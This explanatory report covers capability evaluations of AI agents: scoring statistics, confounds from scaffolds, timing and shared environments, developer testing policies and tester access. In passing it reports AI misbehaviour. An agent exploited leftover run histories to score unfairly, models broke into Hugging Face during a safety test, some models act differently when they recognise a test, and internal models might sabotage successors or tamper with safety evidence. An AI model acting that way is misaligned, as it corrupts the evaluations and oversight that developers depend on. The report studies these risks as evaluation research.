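# How test timing and the presence of other agents affect capability evaluations of AI agents

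## What does a capability test of an AI agent measure?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repair software, handle an office workflow or break into a computer network. Developers and governments use the results when deciding whether a model is safe to train further, use inside the company or release. Tests of early language models mostly consisted of one question and one answer. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. It changes files and databases as it works, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. The same agent may also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, left agent tests out of its best-practice document because such tests raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and the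 computer environment the agent works in.

An agent's score depends on the model, but also on when the evaluator runs the test, when they read the result, and which other agents share the environment. All of these can affect the score on a single coding task.

### One coding task, from prompt to score

A task in an agent test has an instruction, a starting environment and a way of checking the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in which the agent must fix a security bug that lets people log in to a program with an empty password. Harbor, a software framework for running agent tests, stores each task as a folder of files.

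A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the start until it is scored. The evaluator's software first starts a fresh container, an isolated computing environment that holds the faulty program. The scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, then sends the model the bug report. In the setup that EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, documents for SWE-bench Verified (500 bug reports from real Python projects), the agent has little more than a command line. The model writes a command to list the files, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation. This loop repeats as the model opens the login code, edits it, and so on. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), a guide to one minimal scaffold, the loop continues even if a command is badly formatted or takes too long, and the scaffold just adds an error message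 to the conversation.

The endpoint is when the evaluator stops asking the agent for actions. In that scaffold, a run ends when the agent prints an agreed phrase to submit its work, or when the run reaches a limit on cost or number of steps. So two runs with the same half-finished repair may end differently only because one evaluator set a higher limit.

The scorer then checks the agent's work. For the login bug, two test files must pass, one for an empty password and one for a missing password value. A Harbor task has a script that runs such tests and writes the score to a file. Anthropic's illustration adds more checks, including a second language model that grades the quality of the code and a search of the security log for a blocked login. However, Anthropic notes that in practice coding tests mostly use unit tests and a quality rubric.

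Most scorers grade a run by the state of the environment at the end. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between apparent and actual success in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records. The benchmark's scorer also fails a run that makes the right change plus an unwanted one.

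### From single runs to a score

Each run of a task yields a pass or a fail. If an agent passes c of n runs, c/n estimates its probability of success on that task. The average of these fractions over all tasks is pass@1, the success rate over single runs. Most published agent scores are pass@1 scores.

An agent that succeeds most of the time may not be good enough for a bank or a hospital. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a metric called pass^k. It is the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each run of a task has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

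Pass^3 has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Its pass@1 is 70%, and cubing that gives 34%, but its true pass^3 is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, which is 43%. This gap grows as the tasks become more unequal, and it can be large in real data. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. The model must therefore succeed almost every time on roughly half of the tasks and be unreliable on much of the rest. Kimi-K3 trailed it by 9 points on pass@1 (57.37%) and by 30 on pass^20 (17.60%), so the gap between two models can depend heavily on which measure is used.

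When pass^2 is estimated from a few runs, squaring the observed success rate gives a result that is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. With 3 successes in 4 runs, squaring 0.75 gives 0.56. The unbiased estimate, which *τ-bench* uses, is the share of possible pairs of runs in which both succeeded. Here that is 3 pairs out of 6, or 0.50. Both calculations assume independent runs, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that coupling between runs often makes the formula invalid.

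Any such score carries an error from chance. Its usual measure is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the score that endless repetition of the whole test would give. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed success rate and n is now the number of tasks, with one run each. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to about 70%. That is a wide range for a test of respectable size.

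Running the same tasks more times reduces the uncertainty in an agent's average score only up to a limit. Scores vary because tasks differ in difficulty and because results on the same task differ from run to run, and repetition reduces only the second source of variation. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain success, a second run per task cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Counting repeated runs as new tasks therefore understates the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a mean of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

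Whether differences in question difficulty should count towards the error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and it can be measured to any desired precision by repeating them enough times. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and estimating it precisely requires more questions. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the one that matters for a safety decision, because the concern is what an agent can do across many similar tasks rather than whether it can fix one particular login page.

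A single run can give a misleading score. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on commercial office software, one model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 on the same task from identical starting states. Whole-benchmark scores vary too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs.

### A score belongs to a model under stated conditions

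Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with each model attempting each task once. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the evaluator ran enough tasks to rule out chance, it would still be unclear what the gap measures.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, use this pair of scores to separate three questions. If both models ran with the same scaffold, environment, scorer and budget, the gap supports a claim about how the models compare on that reference setup. If each model ran inside an agent that its makers had tuned for it, the gap is between two complete systems, and nobody can say how much of it comes from the model. The third question, robustness, is whether either conclusion still holds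 when the evaluator deliberately changes the conditions, for example by replacing a fixed collection of web pages with the live web.

Their position paper offers no new measurements, but it usefully proposes that evaluators declare two things before a test. The first is the candidate boundary, which specifies which components belong to the thing under test. The second is the condition policy, which specifies whether everything outside the boundary stays fixed or varies over a list written in advance. The same change can count differently depending on the boundary. Rewording the instructions is a fair robustness test of a bare model, but it creates a different product if the instructions are part of what is being tested. A difference that is neither part of the candidate nor on the list is a confound.

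A capability test has been compared to a wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wings in one because the airflow is the same for both, and the results hold for that airflow.

Test conditions can change an agent's score substantially. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic reports a larger difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the test, such as marking 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Several things changed at once, so the case does not show how much each contributed, but it shows that a score can be off by more than 50 percentage points with no change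 in the model.

One objection to a shared reference setup is that no scaffold is neutral. Zhu and colleagues concede that a scaffold may suit one family of models better than another, and that a test using a production scaffold built around one model may partly measure how well other models fit that scaffold. They respond by publishing the setup and limiting their claim to it. That works for ranking models, but I think it works less well for deciding whether a model is dangerous, where the worry is usually what a capable person could get out of the model with the best scaffold available.

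Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Epoch AI thinks that assessing frontier capabilities requires using leading products such as Claude Code, although this makes results somewhat less reproducible.

### Three meanings of timing, three roles for other agents

Timing can refer to the stage of the model's development. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an early checkpoint may fail the login task because it has not yet learned enough. In that case, the evaluator is testing a different model from the final one, and the difference in score reflects a real difference in capability.

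Test timing can also refer to the hour or date of the run. The checkpoint is the same, but the servers may be busier at noon than at midnight, or a package that the task downloads may have changed since last month. In its comparison of companies that host open models, Epoch AI found that some returned errors because of rate limits, and it counted those errors as failed answers even though they had nothing to do with what the models could do.

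Lastly, the result depends on when the evaluator checks the outcome. Suppose the agent repairs the login code and restarts the service, which takes a minute. A scorer that checks the login after ten seconds will test the old code and record a failure.

Other agents can also enter a test in different ways. They may be teammates, as when one agent writes the repair and another reviews it. The candidate is then the team, and its score can't be attributed to either member alone. Or the agent may work alone but have information about peers, for example because its instructions mention that other agents are attempting the same bug. The peers don't touch its files, so any effect must come from a change in the agent's own behaviour.

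Other runs can affect an agent's score even when the agent has no sign of them. Evaluators commonly run many tasks at once on shared machines, and if memory runs short, several runs fail together. Shared data can also raise scores. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Li and colleagues reset the database and open a separate tool session for every attempt to prevent such leaks. Once an agent finds another run's files, it also has information about a peer.

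### The parts of an observed score

Miller writes a score as a mean plus a random part. Splitting the mean by condition gives a longer sum:

Y = A + S + D + R + T + P + X + ε

Y is the observed score. A is the ability of one checkpoint under reference conditions: the reference scaffold, an ordinary day, no other agents, and an outcome that the evaluator reads after everything has settled. The next six terms are changes in the score caused by departures from those conditions. S comes from a different scaffold, D from the hour or date, R from when the evaluator reads the outcome, T from teammates, P from information about peers, and X from other runs that share machines or data. The last term, ε, is chance. For a single pass-or-fail run, A and the six changes add up to the probability of success. If that probability is 0.6, ε is +0.4 when the agent passes and −0.6 when it fails.

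A single run is not enough to separate these terms. Over a hundred runs under the same conditions, the average of ε becomes small, but the other seven terms stay combined because every run shares them. The standard error can therefore be small even when a slow server or a leaky database causes a large error. If the servers were slow all evening, every run that evening has the same D, and the result looks exactly like that of a weaker model.

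The same problem affects comparisons over time. Say a March checkpoint scores 58% in March and a June checkpoint scores 62% in June, on enough tasks to rule out chance. The four-point difference combines the changes in A and D, plus a change in S if someone updated the scaffold in between. Running both checkpoints in June on the same scaffold removes most of the ambiguity.

Adding the terms is a simplification, because they can depend on one another. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, so S varies with A. Slow servers do much more harm in a run with a tight time limit than in one with no limit, so an evaluator who has measured the effect of a busy server under a one-hour limit does not know its effect under a ten-hour limit.

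## When are models tested during development and release?

A developer produces many checkpoints of a model before releasing one to the public. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The developer's employees often start using the model before customers do.

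Evaluators can test models during pretraining, between rounds of reinforcement learning, before internal use, before release and after release. A test at one of these points can miss a problem that would be obvious at another.

### What a test at each stage can find

A developer could first notice that a model is becoming dangerous during pretraining, but agent tests don't work well at that stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, warns in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a benchmark might not be informative before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A model that hasn't learned to write commands in the format its scaffold expects will fail the login repair, even if its training data covered passwords thoroughly. A low score during pretraining is therefore weak evidence of safety.

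Developers can follow perplexity instead, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. OpenAI considers perplexity a model's closest equivalent to an IQ score, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a news report in Ukrainian. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, and it would use perplexity alongside other tests to measure progress. It concedes that such numbers don't guarantee that people can control the model. A developer who saw an unexpectedly low perplexity would know to expect a stronger model, but not whether that model would be good at breaking into networks.

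During RL the model practises acting as an agent, so tests between training rounds can detect skills that it lacked after pretraining. By then it can also do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators now want outside testing during training. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a smart model with bad aims could already cause harm during training or internal tests.

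OpenAI changed its training schedule after the break-in. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested smaller ones. Testing smaller runs first gives useful warning only if the large run behaves like them, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, but acknowledged that new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes rigorous safety arguments difficult.

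By November OpenAI had divided a model's development and release into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The evaluations it describes for the research stage mainly concern alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Capability tests measure what a model is able to do. A model can do well on alignment evaluations and still be able to attack a network if someone gets past its safeguards.

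Testing before internal use matters because employees may give a model more freedom than customers will. Anthropic worries that AI systems used heavily within AI companies could influence how the developer trains their successors and could tamper with the evidence on their safety. A test at this point can show whether the model has the skills for such sabotage. But a test in a bare container provides little evidence of what the model could do with the company's code, its internal tools and thousands of copies running at once.

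The test before release can be the most complete one, because the evaluator has something close to the final model and can try the safeguards that customers will face. Extra time at this stage can change the conclusion. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI judged that its upcoming model Astra might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. After more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached that level. The firmer conclusion came 25 days after the first, so an evaluator with only a week might not have reached it.

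After release, testers can study the system that people actually use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does this to see how models perform in practice and to have a baseline for judging new ones. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests retesting after significant product changes, such as adding web search, allowing customers to fine-tune the model, or letting it read longer documents. It also suggests retesting when outsiders release a new agent framework or discover a way around safeguards, even though the developer has changed nothing.

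A test after release may come too late. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once people have downloaded them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists whether a deployment can be reversed among the factors that should affect when developers test.

### What obliges a developer to test

Many companies publish policies on how they will test for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, compares twelve of these policies. Nine address how often to evaluate, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. A company can time its tests by growth in computing power, by the calendar, or by an event such as a release.

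Anthropic used to schedule tests by both compute and time. In October 2024 it promised a comprehensive assessment for every fourfold increase in "effective compute" or every six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a developer that doubles both its hardware and the efficiency of its algorithms reaches a fourfold increase. The compute rule would bring tests forward if progress sped up, and the six-month rule covered improvements that need little extra compute.

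The original 2023 policy also had a safety margin. Anthropic's evaluators were supposed to design tests that would flag a model while it still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model that had just passed should not have been able to reach that level before its next test. But this required predicting what a model could do with six times as much effective compute. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to make such predictions confidently.

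The calendar rule originally required tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round finished three days late. The company says that its teams used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this system in February 2026. The main deadline now applies to publication. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include capability evaluations for every public model and for internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models covered in earlier reports. But the company no longer commits to running the evaluations at any particular point in training.

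Months can pass between a model's first internal use and the first regular report that covers it. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic starts using a new model internally the day after that date, publishes the report a month later, and publishes the next one six months after that. The first regular report to cover the new model would then appear about seven months after Anthropic started using it.

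Under a second rule for such cases, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. This shortens the gap considerably, but the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when it first uses the model. Someone must have tested the model or noticed what it can do before Anthropic can make that determination.

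OpenAI decides when to test models based on events, such as a planned release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only employees use it. It also covers major changes to how an existing model is available, and minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will choose a checkpoint to test during development.

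An event rule spares a company pointless tests by requiring them only when something has changed, but the company has to recognise the change. OpenAI can't know that a minor update has brought an unexpected jump in capability unless it tests the update in some way. Inexpensive automated tests on every version would do much to solve this, and OpenAI does require such tests for every covered model before deployment. The framework dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised to revise it.

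The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also aimed for tests at set intervals: every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025, the company replaced these intervals with an intention to test its most powerful models regularly.

| Developer or code | Type of trigger | What sets it off | Date and status |
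|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Compute or elapsed time | "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements" | October 2024; replaced February 2026 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Elapsed time | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | July 2026; current |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Event | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | July 2026; current |
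| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Event plus deadline | "Within 30 days of determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | July 2026; current |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Event | Planned release of any frontier model | April 2025; revision promised |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Event | An agent, even an internal one, that is "a substantial increase in the capability frontier" | April 2025; revision promised |
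| OpenAI, version 2 | Event | "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" | April 2025; revision promised |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Forecast | Possible severe risk before release, which leads to a test of "an appropriate checkpoint during development" | April 2025; revision promised |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 | Compute and elapsed time | Sixfold effective compute; three months of fine-tuning progress | May 2024; replaced February 2025 |
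| EU Code of Practice | Elapsed time | An updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | July 2025 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Besides the six-monthly reports, it calls for lighter tests at trigger points that companies define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

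California's Senate Bill 53 also leaves the schedule of capability tests largely to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and they must comply with it. Such promises were all voluntary before, but now a company that writes a strict testing interval into its framework takes on a legal duty that a vaguer competitor avoids. OpenAI has put its answers to regulators in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

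### Why the tested version may differ from the released one

Developers usually keep improving a model while evaluators test it. An evaluator may spend two weeks on one checkpoint and then find that the company plans to release a later one. If the two checkpoints differ only slightly, the old results may still be a good guide, but the evaluator can't tell how much they differ without testing the later checkpoint too.

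UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, by having each attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. The earlier checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, so that the successes fell at random among the runs, the earlier checkpoint would get three or fewer about 18.5% of the time and six or more another 18.5% of the time. The chance of a gap at least this large in either direction is therefore 37% (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

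These counts don't show whether the newer checkpoint improved or stayed the same. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points worse to about 60 points better. An evaluator would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, which is expensive when each run is a long attack on a whole network.

The difference between the two checkpoints matters less for some safety decisions because an attacker can often try again. If the earlier checkpoint's true success rate is 30% and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). At a 60% success rate, the chance is 99%. Three successes in ten already showed that the model could complete this attack, so a developer deciding whether the model needs strong safeguards wouldn't have to wait for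 proof that the next checkpoint was better.

Better elicitation can also make the released model more capable than the tested one, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A user may build a better scaffold, write better instructions or pay for more computation while the model works (a larger inference budget). Claude Opus 4.5's second score on CORE-Bench was much higher partly because the scaffold was less restrictive.

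Evaluations can omit even very basic techniques. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, or best-of-N, in which the evaluator keeps the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps systematically. It did not publish how much these techniques would have raised the scores.

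With best-of-N, an agent that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The extra attempts only help if the user can recognise the successful one. A hacker who has got into a computer knows it, but a novice who asks for a laboratory procedure may not be able to pick the correct answer out of ten plausible ones. The same increase in inference budget can therefore raise some risks much more than others.

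OpenAI tries to anticipate these gains by testing with the strongest system settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. To find out what a determined attacker could extract, it tests a version of the model that, unlike the released one, rarely refuses dangerous requests. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the real world.

It is sensible to read a capability score as a lower bound, but this doesn't show how far above the bound the true ability lies. Testing can also overestimate a model. UK AISI points out that this happens if evaluators tune their scaffold on the same tasks that they later use for the score, so it keeps separate sets of tasks for development and testing. An evaluator who reuses old tasks to retest quickly after a scaffold update could easily lose that separation.

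### How much time outside testers get

Developers have an interest in good results, so outside testers provide a useful check. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. Such connections limit how many requests users can send, so the testers soon hit the limit and couldn't run large evaluations in the time they had.

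The evidence comes from interviews, and Axios doesn't say how many tests were affected or how long the average window was. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* had already mentioned similar reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

A few days are not enough for a thorough test. UK AISI estimated, before February 2025, how long each level of its own testing takes:

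- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting.
- Tests with manual elicitation and some expert probing take one to two weeks.
- Full expert testing, which can include studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, can take several weeks.

UK AISI plans to start with automated tests and investigate further if the results are worrying. A tester with three days might finish the automated tests but would have no time to follow up on the results. UK AISI also warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. A short window therefore leaves testers with the evidence that is least useful for determining whether a model is dangerous.

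More time would not solve every testing problem. Good cyber tests have become expensive to build and run. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can mislead even a tester who has months.

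Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they examine, and one who complains too much about getting only three days of access may get none next time. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises independent capability tests only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

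OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing models more often because advances in reasoning allowed it to improve them with less additional training. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with this pace, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were still valid. This approach is reasonable for a minor update to a well-understood model, but harder to defend for a much more capable model, because that is when an old automated test is most likely to miss something.

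Competition is the other reason. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about every other, which leaves none of them with a reason to wait. It also supports common rules on testing time at least as well as it supports short tests, since a minimum window for everyone would not make any company fall behind its competitors.

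Later in 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November it acknowledged that its new safety requirements were slowing releases. This suggests that companies can take more time before release when they think the danger is serious enough.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training instead of waiting for the last few days before release.

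OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, and can talk to the researchers responsible for the work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring that focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training.

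Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour. It will also check whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The team will have months rather than a few days, and access to training records will allow it to investigate why a model behaves as it does.

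In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that the arrangement still falls short of what Altman promised. He praises the choice of evaluators but says that access to some internal resources for particular assessments is not employee-level access. The published terms support him on this point. For example, Apollo will get selected models and checkpoints, so OpenAI retains some control over what the team sees.

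OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo can publish. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are considerably better than silence, but readers may sometimes learn that evidence exists without being able to judge it.

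The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they don't replace outside tests of what a model can do. A company with excellent embedded evaluators could still give the people testing its models for cyber or biological capabilities only three days before a release.

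## How often should a capability test be repeated?

A test result describes a model on one date, but developers keep improving their models. How soon to test again depends on how fast the capability is growing, how far below the dangerous level the last result was, and how long the developer would need to respond. Company rules have mostly used intervals of three or six months. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when such an interval is too long.

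### Growth between two tests

If a capability doubles every d months, then over h months it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(h/d)

The best-known doubling times come from METR's measurements of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR estimates this length for each task, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

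METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. UK AISI and Anthropic later reported doubling times of about four months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | How long a fourfold margin lasts |
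|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× | 14 months |
| 4 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 8× | 8 months |
| 89 days | 2.0× | 4.1× | 17× | 178 days |

The last column concerns the safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous once it can handle tasks B times as long as it can now, the margin lasts d × log₂(B) months, where d is the doubling time in months. Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks and would become dangerous at four-hour tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, it reaches that length in 14 months, so a developer who tests every six months gets at least two tests first. With a doubling time of 89 days, it reaches that length in 178 days, a few days before the next test.

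The developer also needs time to run the test and put safeguards in place. If that takes L months, the interval h has to satisfy:

h + L ≤ d × log₂(B)

With a four-month doubling time, a fourfold margin and three months to respond, the longest safe interval between tests is five months. With an 89-day doubling time, it is less than three months. If the model's true time horizon was already twice the measured one at the first test, the margin runs out one doubling time sooner.

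These doubling times are least certain for the strongest models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. The January update doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31 of 228.

The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise could lower the 50% time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. If a time horizon appears to grow fourfold in two 89-day doublings, and only the later measurement needs the 30% correction, the true growth is 2.8-fold and the doubling time is about 120 days. This error alone could therefore explain the difference between 89 days and four months.

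A doubling time measured on software tasks may also be wrong for other skills. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A developer worried about biological weapons can't assume that the relevant skills follow the software trend.

A doubling time is an average, so even a correct one can miss a sudden jump. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. If a jump like this happens at a random time between two tests, the evaluator learns of it half an interval late on average, which is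 three months if tests are run every six months.

### Tests that fail to detect the danger

Frequent testing helps only if the tests can detect the capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how test quality affects the delay in detecting dangerous capabilities. The model places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, and the true level rises as AI systems improve.

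The model has three main assumptions. Evaluators can rank their tests by the level of danger each one detects. Each level of danger has a detection rate, which is higher when evaluators have more good tests for that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The model also excludes false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

With a constant detection rate k, the chance that the evaluators have still not noticed a crossed threshold is:

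chance of a miss = exp(−k × x)

Here x is how far the true danger has risen above the threshold. If the detection rate varies, k × x is replaced by the sum of the rates over all the levels between the threshold and the true danger.

Bova and colleagues set the danger threshold at 5 and assume that danger rises by one unit per time step. Their better set of tests detects the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. A set with a quarter of the detection rate detects it 1.5 steps late on average and has a chance of just under 10% of missing it altogether. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these figures. For example, the chance that the weaker set has not detected the crossing by the time danger reaches 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

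The results get much worse if evaluators run out of good tests soon after the threshold. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set misses the crossing about 41% of the time (exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) ≈ 0.41). The better set still misses it only about 10% of the time, because it has one unit of good coverage just above the threshold.

Bova and colleagues identify two kinds of failure: bias, where the estimate falls further and further below the true level of danger, and late detection of a crossed threshold. Fixing one can leave the other in place. For example, an evaluator who puts every test just above the threshold will probably notice the crossing, but will see no trend beforehand and may not have prepared a response. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

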